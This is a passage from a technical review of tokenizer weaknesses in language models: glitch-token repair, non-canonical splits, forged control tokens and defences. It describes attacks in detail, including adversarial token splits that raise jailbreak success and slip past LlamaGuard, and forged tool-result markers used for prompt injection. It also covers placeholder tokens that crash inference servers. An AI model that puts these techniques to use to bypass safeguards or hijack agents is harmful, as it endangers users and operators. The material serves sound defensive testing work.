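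Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88%, but they used the same prompt wording to find the glitch tokens and to train the branches. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B was 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues got 68.07% on that model with different prompts and a test that also covered spelling and counting. The extra tasks don't seem to explain the gap, because GlitchCleaner's average over ten models was slightly lower on repetition alone. More likely, the branches partly learned to answer one particular question.

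### Why deleting merge rules fails

Many operators run a fixed model that they have tested and approved, and they would have to test it again if they changed its internals. They can still change which tokens it receives. BPE creates a glitch token by merging two smaller pieces, so the simplest idea is to delete that merge rule and give the model the pieces instead.

Tang and colleagues tried this on two models and ran into a problem with tokens such as "rastructure". It is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". With the rule removed, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on a word it used to handle.

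| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.82% | 9.73% | 17.17% | 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.73% | 6.48% | 11.86% | 12.74% |

The overall rate rises because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens. In Llama, deleting the rules fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

Deleting more rules, so that the pieces also split, damaged more normal tokens at each step but did not reliably fix more glitch tokens. In Llama, the share of glitch tokens fixed went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then to 37.84%, while in Qwen it rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. Models can often read unusually split text, but the best split varies by token.

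### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and builds a table that replaces individual glitch tokens with sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. To find these sequences, it treats the positions between bytes as nodes in a graph, and each normal token in the vocabulary that matches the bytes between two positions as an edge. Every path from start to finish is a candidate unless it uses a control token or adds more than eight tokens.

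There can be too many routes to test, so GlitchPatch first ranks them by how often the model fails on their individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs, with a small penalty for length. It then fully tests the top eight. Testing only the top-ranked route would have fixed 71.83% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens instead of 87.50%.

A candidate must pass three basic checks, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. It also gets a score from twelve further test prompts. For a glitch token *g* and a candidate path *p*, the score is

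*U*(*g*, *p*) = *F*/*m* − κ(*R*/*m*₊) − λ(Δ/*B*)

- *m* is the number of test prompts (12), and *m*₊ is how many of them the model passes with the original token.
- *F* is the number of failed prompts that the candidate fixes, and *R* is the number of passed prompts that it breaks.
- Δ is the number of tokens added, and *B* is the limit of 8.
- κ and λ set the penalties for broken prompts and added length, with default values of 2 and 0.02.

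Suppose "zorvane" is a glitch token, and the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts that contain it. Three candidates that passed the basic checks might score as follows.

| Candidate | Tokens added | Fixed | Broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zor + vane | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.5000 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.4975 |
| z + orv + ane | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.5833 − 0.5000 − 0.0050 = 0.0783 |
| zo + rva + ne | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5000 − 0.5000 − 0.0050 = −0.0050 |

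With either of the first two candidates, the model passes ten prompts. The first scores much higher because it breaks no prompts, and in this example one broken prompt lowers the score as much as six fixed prompts raise it. GlitchPatch requires a score above 0.05, so it would reject the third candidate even though that candidate raises the number of passes from four to nine.

If the model fails all twelve prompts with the original token, *m*₊ is zero and the score is undefined, so GlitchPatch leaves the token unchanged. This affected only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, but they are among those that most need repair.

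GlitchPatch then tests the best of the eight candidates on four prompts that weren't used to select it, because it may have been selected partly by luck. If the candidate fails on any of these prompts, GlitchPatch keeps the original token. It doesn't try the runner-up, because testing one candidate after another would turn the confirmation into another round of selection.

When the model is in use, the ordinary tokenizer runs first, and GlitchPatch then looks up each id in its table. If "rastructure" appears as its own token, GlitchPatch replaces its id, and the new sequence always decodes to the same text. "Infrastructure" has a different id, so it is unchanged, which avoids the damage that deleting the merge rule caused.

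### What the GlitchPatch results cover

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and cut the average glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The share fixed ranged from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. Tang and colleagues ran the three older methods on the same models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Preparation time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
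| GlitchProber | activations | 24.63% | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | added branches | 70.73% | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.10% | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

These comparisons need some caution because the team that ran them also designed GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. How much GlitchProber slows a model depends on the implementation. Fan and colleagues' simple version slowed Llama 2 from 66.30 to 11.82 tokens per second, a far greater slowdown than the table shows. Still, GlitchPatch has a large advantage, and an operator can try it or remove it without changing the model. The operator has to rebuild its replacement table whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, including after fine-tuning.

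*GlitchPatch* also reports that no normal token got worse. This follows from the design, because normal tokens are never in the table and the model receives the same input as before. In a more informative test, the model answered questions about the other words in 1,500 sentences that each contained a repaired token. Six answers improved and seven got worse, so the replacements seem to do little harm to the model's handling of the surrounding text.

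The headline figure covers only repeating, spelling and counting. A model can do all three with a product name and still fail to identify the product. The practical tasks partly test for this, but the models still got about a third of the answers wrong after the repair. The paper gives no scores for ordinary words on these tasks, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from glitch tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks. GlitchPatch changes only the model's input, so it can't stop the model from outputting a glitch token.

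The biggest omission in GlitchPatch's evaluation is deliberate attack. The safety test inserted random glitch tokens, so its result is an average over them, whereas an attacker would look for the tokens that still work. After the repair, 3,681 glitch tokens remained in Qwen3.8-27B, including 1,473 for which GlitchPatch had no possible replacement. Anyone relying on GlitchPatch for security should rerun the safety tests using only the tokens it failed to fix.

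## When the same text can be split in several ways

GlitchPatch can replace one token with several because a vocabulary usually has more than one way to spell a string. The sequence that the tokenizer normally produces is called the canonical tokenization, and any other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". Models train almost entirely on canonical sequences, so they have rarely seen other splits, even of common text.

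Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use a toy vocabulary that contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization of "revolution" is the single token. To count every possible split, let *N*(*j*) be the number of ways to split the first *j* letters, with *N*(0) = 1. Then

*N*(*j*) = Σ *N*(*i*), summed over every *i* for which letters *i* + 1 to *j* form a token

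| Letters so far | Tokens that can end here | Ways to split |
|---|---|---|
| r | r | 1 |
| re | e, re | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| rev, revo | single letters only | 2 |
| revol | l, ol | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| revolu to revolutio | single letters only | 4 |
| revolution | n, ution, revolution | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

The word has nine splits, eight of them non-canonical. Ten such words in a row would have about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) splits, so a developer can't test a model on every split of even a short message.

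### How well models read unfamiliar splits

Models handle these splits better than their training would suggest. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random or into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
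| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A different split can even improve a model's performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models seem to cope with unusual splits partly by rebuilding the tokens they know. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters and looked for the canonical tokens in their internal activations. Each model's best layer contained between 51% and 97% of these tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Erasing the rebuilt tokens from the early layers onwards sharply reduced accuracy, so the models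 were using them. But the recovery rate doesn't fully explain how well a model copes. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51–55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56–71% and lost 31 to 36.

English is also a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered scores by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. The models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

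### Refusals that don't carry over

A model is a security problem if it understands an unusual split but doesn't apply its safety training to it. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Tokenization* on small versions of Llama 3 (1B), Gemma 2 (2B) and OLMo 2 (7B). They started with one request for malware and sampled random splits of it at increasing distances from the canonical one. They scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a full and relevant answer).

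The canonical split tended to score lowest. Llama 3's scores rose and then fell as the splits became more unusual, perhaps because the request became harder for the model to interpret.

Geh and colleagues then used an automatic search to choose splits for 665 harmful requests from three collections, leaving the wording unchanged. The table gives the average score with the canonical split, then with the chosen one.

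| Model | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100) | MasterKey (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

All nine scores rose, though by very different amounts. AutoDAN, an existing attack that adds text around the request, did much better than the chosen splits on Gemma 2, scoring 0.429 on AdvBench. The two methods also work together. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN scored 0.239 on AdvBench by itself and 0.670 when combined with the chosen splits.

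The same splits got more requests past separate safety filters. LlamaGuard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.27% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.15% with the splits chosen for Llama 3, even though the search had not targeted the filter. ShieldGemma performed poorly even on the canonical form, missing 53% of requests, and the splits raised that to 63%. More generally, two models with different tokenizers may classify the same text differently.

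Geh and colleagues also tested prompt injection by ending harmless requests with an instruction to print an offensive sentence. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and sentence, choosing how the added instruction was split into tokens raised the average success rate in all three models.

### Is post-training too small?

Geh and colleagues attribute the results to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses so much text that the model learns to associate a string's meaning with many of its splits. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, so refusals may stay tied to the canonical split. They suggest that a full fix might require building safety into pretraining.

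There is good evidence for the claim about pretraining. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found that as OLMo-2-7B's pretraining went on, different splits of the same prompt produced increasingly similar activations in every layer they examined except the last. Zheng and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated unusually split words 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the chat version.

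The claim about post-training is harder to accept, because some of what models learn in post-training carries over to unusual splits. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into characters, the models wrote badly misspelled nonsense. Fine-tuning on instructions and replies largely fixed this, although the training text was all in canonical form. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2's success on programming problems with unusual splits also rose sharply at this stage. Its success with normal prompts rose too, so part of the gain reflects a better model.

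Zheng and colleagues traced the improvement to the separation between the instruction and the reply. When they removed the chat template from the fine-tuning data, the share of correctly spelled words in the replies fell from 79% to 7%. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked as well as the template, so the effect doesn't depend on control tokens. The base model apparently treated the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them, while the fine-tuned model had learned to write a clean reply whatever came before it.

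So a small amount of training on canonical text can change how a model handles other splits, and scale alone doesn't explain why refusals carry over less well. The chat model still scored only 55.8% at telling unusual splits from real misspellings, where guessing would score 50%. Perhaps safety training includes few harmful requests that look garbled, and the model interprets them correctly but doesn't refuse. This is a guess, since Zheng and colleagues didn't study refusals.

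Small-scale training can also work well when it includes varied splits. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on word puzzles in canonical form, and random splits cut its accuracy by 29.8%. When they fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, each split at random in ten ways, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions. Ghosh and Jyothi found that similar training in English alone also helped in other languages. These experiments measured accuracy rather than safety, but varied splits are worth trying in safety fine-tuning before moving safety into pretraining, which would be far more expensive.

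### Who can choose the split

A person who writes a web page, an email or a chat message can't use this attack, because the server's tokenizer converts the text to the canonical split. The toolbox paper *AdversariaLLM* (2025) notes that attacks designed with token ids often rely on sequences that no text can produce. Geh and colleagues' search also requires the model's output probabilities, which many closed services withhold.

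The attacker has to supply token ids. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but they can also fine-tune the refusals away, so unusual splits add little risk there. The main risk is a server that accepts lists of ids from strangers. The prompt injection test also assumes an attacker who can add ids to another person's request, which is much more access than the owner of a web page has.

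### Re-encoding the input

An operator who must accept token ids can decode them to text and encode the text again, which replaces an attacker's unusual split with the canonical one. Geh and colleagues say that this completely solves the problem if each string has only one encoding and each encoding only one string, but real vocabularies don't meet that condition.

In Gemma 2, ids 330 and 235317 both decode to "q" because the vocabulary has a token for every byte value in addition to the ordinary character tokens. If a caller sends one of these ids, re-encoding may return the other, and the model gets a different vector from the one the caller intended. This could disrupt legitimate work that needs exact ids, such as research on embeddings. It doesn't let the attacker regain control of the split, because the tokenizer still determines the final split.

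Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The two larger totals probably overstate the problem. Decoders typically show a replacement symbol for a token that holds only part of a character, so all such tokens look identical when software decodes them one at a time, and 800 of them would make about 320,000 pairs. In a complete sequence, neighbouring tokens usually supply the missing bytes.

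The software should decode the whole token sequence at once. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* formally demonstrates that converting tokens to text step by step can produce a different result than decoding them together. A server can reject sequences containing bytes that never form valid text.

Re-encoding can also create a new vulnerability. If an attacker spells out a control token in ordinary tokens, decoding produces the control token's text, and a tokenizer with default settings will convert that text into the reserved id. The encoder must therefore treat message text as ordinary characters. An operator who uses GlitchPatch should apply it after re-encoding, since its replacements are non-canonical and re-encoding would undo them.

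### When the canonical split is the bad one

Re-encoding can't help when the tokenizer's own split causes the problem. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports such cases among tokens that contain part of a character. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of these incomplete tokens, which can form about 71,000 valid pairs.

In one example from Qwen2.5, one token contains the first two bytes of a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and another contains that letter's last byte followed by a complete Chinese character. Together they form valid text, but the two scripts rarely appear side by side, so this pair of tokens probably never appeared in the model's training data. When Jang and colleagues asked what the phrase meant, the model's response treated the Devanagari letter as unreadable.

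They built up to 100 such pairs for each of five models, using only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary. A pair counted as a failure if the model couldn't repeat it in any of four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. They also split the original phrases at character boundaries, which gave the model the same text in a non-canonical form.

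| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete pairs | Incomplete pairs, split at characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The new split removed almost all the failures in Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3.1, so the incomplete tokens must have caused them. It helped EXAONE much less and Command R not at all. Those two models may have trouble with the strange mixture of scripts however the tokenizer divides it, or with the unfamiliar split itself.

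Unlike the splits that Geh and colleagues chose, these pairs come from ordinary text, so anyone who can type a message can use them. Jang and colleagues suggest that a person could escape action against their account by picking a username that an AI moderator can't repeat. They didn't test this on a working moderation system.

An audit for under-trained tokens would miss the problem, because each token is well trained and only the combination is unfamiliar. Jang and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete tokens out of the vocabulary before the model is trained. A developer can prune them from the finished tokenizer or stop BPE from making merges that cross character boundaries.

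## Testing whether untrusted text can produce control tokens

Even with a well-trained vocabulary, an outsider may be able to forge a message boundary by typing out a control token. Anyone with the tokenizer files and the chat template can test for this without running the model.

### The test step by step

The tester first needs a list of the control tokens the template emits. Searching the template's source code can miss some, because a template can assemble a token from pieces as it runs, for example by putting a role name between brackets. Yang and colleagues instead rendered sample conversations and recorded the added tokens that appeared in the output. The samples should use every feature the application uses, including tool requests, tool results and reasoning.

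The tester then renders a harmless conversation and counts each reserved id. Next, they insert the spelling of one control token into a message, render the conversation again and compare the counts. Let *n*(*c*, *t*) be the number of times the reserved id *c* appears when the message contains the text *t*, and let *t*₀ be the harmless text. The tokenizer fails if

*n*(*c*, *t*) > *n*(*c*, *t*₀) for any control token *c* and any text *t*.

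For example, the weather assistant's conversation from the first section has five turn openings under Qwen's template: one each for the system message, the question about Paris, the model's request, the tool result and the new assistant turn. The tester changes only the tool result, which was originally "22".

| Tool result | Turn openings | Tags closing a tool result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
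| "22" | 5 | 1 | baseline |
| "22" and the turn-opening marker | 6 | 1 | fails |
| "22" and the tag that closes a tool result | 5 | 2 | fails |
| "22" and both, encoded as ordinary text | 5 | 1 | passes |

Checking only whether an id is present would miss both failures, because the template already emits those ids. Zhan and colleagues used this kind of test. They counted a token only if its id appeared when the message contained the token's spelling and was absent otherwise, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

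The tester should repeat the procedure for user messages, tool results and any other field that outsiders can fill. The choice of encoding function also matters. Yang and colleagues tested both the plain encoder and the function that renders a whole conversation, since servers use the latter. They tried each spelling alone, inside a sentence, repeated, surrounded by spaces or line breaks, and in alternative Unicode forms.

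They also generated 16,415 altered spellings by changing letter case, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and converting the text between Unicode forms. By default, 27.3% of these produced a reserved id. Filters that search for the exact spellings blocked all of the successful variants, so those variants probably still contained an exact spelling. Some Unicode conversions, for example, leave plain English letters and punctuation unchanged. For a tester with limited time, covering every control token and every input field is probably more useful than inventing strange variants.

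Testing can prove that a tokenizer is unsafe, but only the design of the encoder can guarantee that it is safe, because nobody can test every possible text.

### Library defaults and switches

The result depends on the software. In Willison's example, the option `split_special_tokens` split a marker into six ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page for its Transformers library, lists this option as off by default. The similarly named `add_special_tokens` controls whether the library automatically adds markers such as start-of-text. Turning it off doesn't stop the tokenizer from recognising markers in a message.

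`split_special_tokens` is also hard to use on a finished prompt. If the server renders the whole conversation as one string and then encodes it with the option on, the tokenizer splits the template's genuine markers as well as the forged ones. A tester should therefore check that the genuine reserved ids are still there. Ding, Xu and colleagues reported in their Black Hat Europe 2025 talk, *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, that about 0% of open models use this protection and that inference software failed to start with it on.

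By default, the `encode` function in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error if the text contains the spelling of a special token. Developers can avoid the error by setting `disallowed_special` to an empty list or calling `encode_ordinary` instead, both of which treat the spelling as ordinary text. Adding the token to `allowed_special` also avoids the error, but `encode` then returns the token's reserved id. That is appropriate for the template, but it would let untrusted text produce a control token.

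The template engine in the open-source program llama.cpp can record which parts of a rendered prompt came from a message, so that the server can treat special tokens differently in those parts. This feature, called input marking, has to be switched on, and it works only if the code that calls the tokenizer uses the marks. In llama.cpp's *server-common.cpp*, the function for prompts with images or audio passes the entire prompt to the tokenizer as one string with special token recognition turned on, so the marks have no effect there. The same file accepts prompts that mix strings with token ids, so a tester should check who can send such prompts.

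The llama.cpp server also has an endpoint that shows how it tokenizes a string. IsaacDynamo (2025), in *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint*, added an option to treat special tokens as plain text. The option affects only that endpoint, so finding no control tokens there doesn't show how the server encodes chat messages.

Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with six chat and tool markers. In version 0.11.0, all six reached the model as reserved ids, from both user messages and tool results.

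| Software | Default treatment of a marker in text | Setting for ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | reserved id | `split_special_tokens=True`, for tokens labelled special |
| tiktoken | error | `encode_ordinary`, or an empty `disallowed_special` |
| llama.cpp, tokenize endpoint | reserved id | `parse_special=false` |
| vLLM 0.11.0, chat | reserved id | the Hugging Face option, with the same limit |

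### Two audits of popular models

Two teams ran large-scale tests of this kind in September 2026. Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, then excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code from the repository. In all 256 remaining models, text in a user message could produce a control token by default. This also happened in all but one of them when the team used the function that renders a whole conversation.

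With `split_special_tokens` on, 145 of the 256 models (56.6%) still failed. The results varied greatly by family.

| Family | Models | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 50.8% |

Zhan and colleagues also went through the hub in order of downloads, but continued until they had 400 models with a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer setup, so they grouped those that behaved identically, leaving 67 distinct configurations. They encoded the spelling of every added token with the option off and on. If the result was the same single id both times, the option had no effect on that token.

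They then counted the missed tokens that mark tool requests, tool results or reasoning and that an attacker could insert through a message. They found at least one in 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models. Those 33 configurations had between 1 and 19 such tokens each, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10 and Qwen3 had 6, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss had none. The option did much better on the markers that separate roles, missing one in only four models.

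Both audits cover tokenizers rather than working applications. A careful operator can use any of these models safely by encoding messages separately. Download counts don't show how many people run a model or how they run it. The audits also leave out models that need custom tokenizer code. They do show that an operator can't rely on the files that come with a popular model, or on the usual option, without running the test.

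### Why the option misses tool markers

The failures all occur because `split_special_tokens` affects only tokens that the model's files label as special. Developers often leave that label off the tags around tool requests, tool results and reasoning. The tokenizer still encodes each of these tags as a single token, and it gives no error or warning when the option skips them.

This is probably because the label also affects the model's output. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page for its lower-level Tokenizers library, the decoder removes special tokens by default when it converts output back to text. This hides end-of-turn markers, which users don't want to see. But when the weather assistant asks for the temperature in Paris, the surrounding program has to find the request, which it can do by looking for the tool-call tags. If the tags were labeled special, the decoder would by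 default delete them before the program could find them.

A setting that developers chose so that programs could read the model's output therefore also determines how much protection its input gets. Developers can avoid this conflict. Ministral-3-8B has a separate tool role and twelve control tokens, all of which its files label as special. A program that reads its output only needs to keep the special tokens when decoding, or look for their ids.

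For an agent, these are the worst tokens to miss, because an attacker who can write the closing tag can make the rest of a web page or email appear to be outside the tool result. How much the model then trusts that text depends on the model and the kind of boundary.

### Why the audits' figures differ

Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of models failed with the option on. Zhan and colleagues found that 64% of models and 49% of configurations were affected. The share of models is higher because popular model families share a tokenizer. The 33 affected configurations cover an average of 7.7 models each, compared with 4.3 for the other 34. Qwen models also raise Yang and colleagues' figure, which would fall to 48% without the 59 models in the audit's Qwen row.

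The two figures for models differ partly because they come from different samples. Yang and colleagues started with 400 models and removed the unsuitable ones, while Zhan and colleagues continued further down the list until they had 400 suitable ones.

The two audits also counted different tokens. Yang and colleagues counted any control token that the template emitted in their sample conversations, including role markers. Zhan and colleagues examined every added token but based their headline figure only on tool and reasoning markers. A model with tool markers in its vocabulary and a simple template that never uses them could therefore pass Yang and colleagues' audit but fail Zhan and colleagues'. The reverse can also happen, because Zhan and colleagues' presence test ignores tokens that the template emits anyway.

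The audits agree well on the model families they share. Both found six tool and reasoning markers that the option does not cover in Qwen models (Qwen3 in one audit and Qwen3.8-27B in the other), and none in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss. For an operator, the result for their own model matters more than either audit's average.

### Crashing the server

A stray control token can also do damage before the model reads it. Models that accept images use a placeholder token to mark where an image belongs in the text, and the server fills that place with the image's data. Ding and colleagues sent text that spelled out a placeholder but attached no image.

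The vLLM server counted the placeholders to determine how many images or videos to expect, then looked up the dimensions of each one. There were no dimensions to look up, so the program failed with an error. GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f*, a copy of the project's security advisory, notes that in some deployments the affected worker process shut down and capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted the process. One server often handles many customers, so a single short message could interrupt service for all of them.

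The same idea worked against two other programs. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one request left the server in a corrupted state and the next crashed the process running on the GPU. In Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, one request made the program read memory outside the permitted area and crash. Ding and colleagues also built a tool that searched automatically for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and it found none. They could not see the internals of the systems they tested this way, so more serious flaws may remain.

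The team reported the problem to developers in July and August 2025. According to the slides, Google, NVIDIA's cloud service, Microsoft and vLLM had fixed it by the time of the talk. Four other projects, including Ollama and TensorRT-LLM, had not responded. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, didn't consider it a vulnerability, and Meta replied that attackers could only disrupt their own service.

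vLLM operators should go by the version number, not the slides. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as vulnerable. It rates the flaw medium, at 6.5 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it high. The 6.5 score is calculated as if the attacker needed an account with basic access, although both entries describe the attack as unauthenticated. Without that requirement, the same formula gives 7.5, which counts as high.

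The test can miss the tokens that cause these crashes, because a tester who renders only text conversations will never see an image placeholder and so won't put it on the list. The list should therefore include every added token in the vocabulary, as in Zhan and colleagues' audit, not only those the template usually emits. Checking the ids is harmless, but anyone who also sends these strings to a running server should use an isolated copy of it.

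### Hosted services

Many companies use a model through a provider's API instead of running it themselves. These APIs often accept only structured messages, each with a role and content, and the provider applies the template and the tokenizer. An attacker calling such an API cannot submit token ids or write a complete prompt with its own role markers.

A structured message format doesn't determine how the provider encodes the content of each message. Ding and colleagues sent ordinary structured messages with the role "user" and put the placeholder in the content. They report that the attack also affected cloud platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. At least some hosted services were therefore converting message text into control tokens in the summer of 2025.

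A customer can't run the test on such a service, because the API doesn't return the ids that the model received. If the model is closed, the customer may not know what its control tokens are called. A rejected message is easy to notice, but a provider can also accept the message and remove the marker, encode it as ordinary text, or convert it into the reserved id. The number of input tokens billed may help distinguish these cases. Qwen3's turn-opening marker, for example, adds one token as a reserved id and six as ordinary text. This is weak evidence, since a provider could also replace the marker with something else before counting.

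The model's behaviour is an even less reliable guide. Zhan and colleagues compared their results for Qwen3-8B with those of *ChatInject*, an earlier paper that had used a hosted API. An attack with forged markers succeeded 84.8% of the time on their own server and 65.9% through the API. An attack with plain words instead of markers also did worse through the API, succeeding 10.7% of the time instead of 20.4%, so something other than the treatment of markers must have differed. The lower success rate for forged markers therefore doesn't show that the provider blocked some of them. Customers who need a definite answer have to ask the provider how it encodes message content, including tool results, and whether it handles markers that its tokenizer doesn't label as special in the same way.

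## Encoding untrusted text so that it cannot produce a control token

An operator whose tokenizer fails the test has to change how the server encodes messages. The goal is the condition from the first section. If *C* is the set of reserved ids and *E* is the function that encodes message text, then

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that an outsider could write.

Yang and colleagues define *C* as the ids that the chat template emits. As in the test, it is safer for *C* to include the id of every added token with a special function, such as the image placeholders in OSV's entry on the vLLM crashes.

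An encoder that returned nothing at all would satisfy this condition, so a usable one must also preserve the text. If *D* is the function that turns tokens back into text, then

*D*(*E*(*t*)) = *t* for every *t*.

Harmless text should also keep its usual tokens, because otherwise the operator would have to test the model again. If *S* is the default encoder, then

*E*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) for every *t* that doesn't spell out a control token.

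Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program, and a tool returns the source file. One line is a Python command that prints the end-of-text marker, which is normal in software for language models. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on Alibaba's early model Qwen-7B, gives two encodings of a similar line, one with the marker as a control token and one with it as ordinary text.

| Encoding | Token ids | Pieces |
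|---|---|---|
| Default | 1350, 445, 151643, 899 | `print`, `("`, the end-of-text marker, `")` |
| Ordinary text | 1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598 | `print`, `("<`, a vertical bar, `endo`, `ft`, `ext`, a vertical bar, `>")` |

By default, the model receives the id for the end of a document in the middle of a line of code.

### Deleting, masking and escaping markers

The simplest defences rewrite the message before tokenization. Deletion removes the spelling of each control token, masking replaces it with a neutral placeholder, and escaping changes some of its characters so that it no longer matches. All three need a complete list of spellings, and all three change the text. After deletion, the coding agent reads `print("")`. If it then saves the file, it breaks a line that the user didn't ask it to change.

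Filters of this kind blocked every altered spelling in Yang and colleagues' test, but none of those spellings had one marker nested inside another. A single pass would delete the inner marker and join the two halves of the outer one, so the filter has to run repeatedly until it finds no markers. Yang and colleagues' version of escaping uses full-width Unicode characters, the wide forms of Latin letters and symbols found in East Asian text. A tokenizer that converts these to plain characters before it looks for markers would undo the escape.

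Rejecting the whole message, as tiktoken does by default, avoids rewriting it, but the owner of a web page could then stop an agent from reading the page by adding a single marker.

Unlike any encoder, deletion can remove the attacker's instruction along with the marker. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, replaces a forged turn and the text inside it, and also removes role headers written in plain words. It uses fixed rules and doesn't call another model. One rule matches the wrapper used in a benchmark's own attack, so it probably helps much more on that benchmark than against real attackers. Rules like these may misidentify which text is an instruction, so they are better as an addition to a safe encoder than as a replacement for one.

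### HTML escaping in Handlebars templates

Some developers already escape untrusted text without choosing to. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses Handlebars, a language for filling in text templates, for prompts. Putting a field's name in double braces inserts its value with HTML escaping, while triple braces insert the raw value. HTML escaping replaces characters such as angle brackets and quotation marks with codes, so that a visitor's text can't become part of a web page's markup.

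Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this also stops forged role markers. In the first part of the study, which used no model, Rashidi escaped the markers of six prompt formats and checked which ones came through unchanged.

| Format | Kinds of marker | Unchanged by escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown headings | 2 | 2 |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels | 2 | 2 |
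| Llama 2 | 6 | 2 |
| ChatML, the format behind Qwen's turn markers | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 0 |
| XML-style role tags | 4 | 0 |

Handlebars escapes angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs, so its protection depends on which punctuation a format uses.

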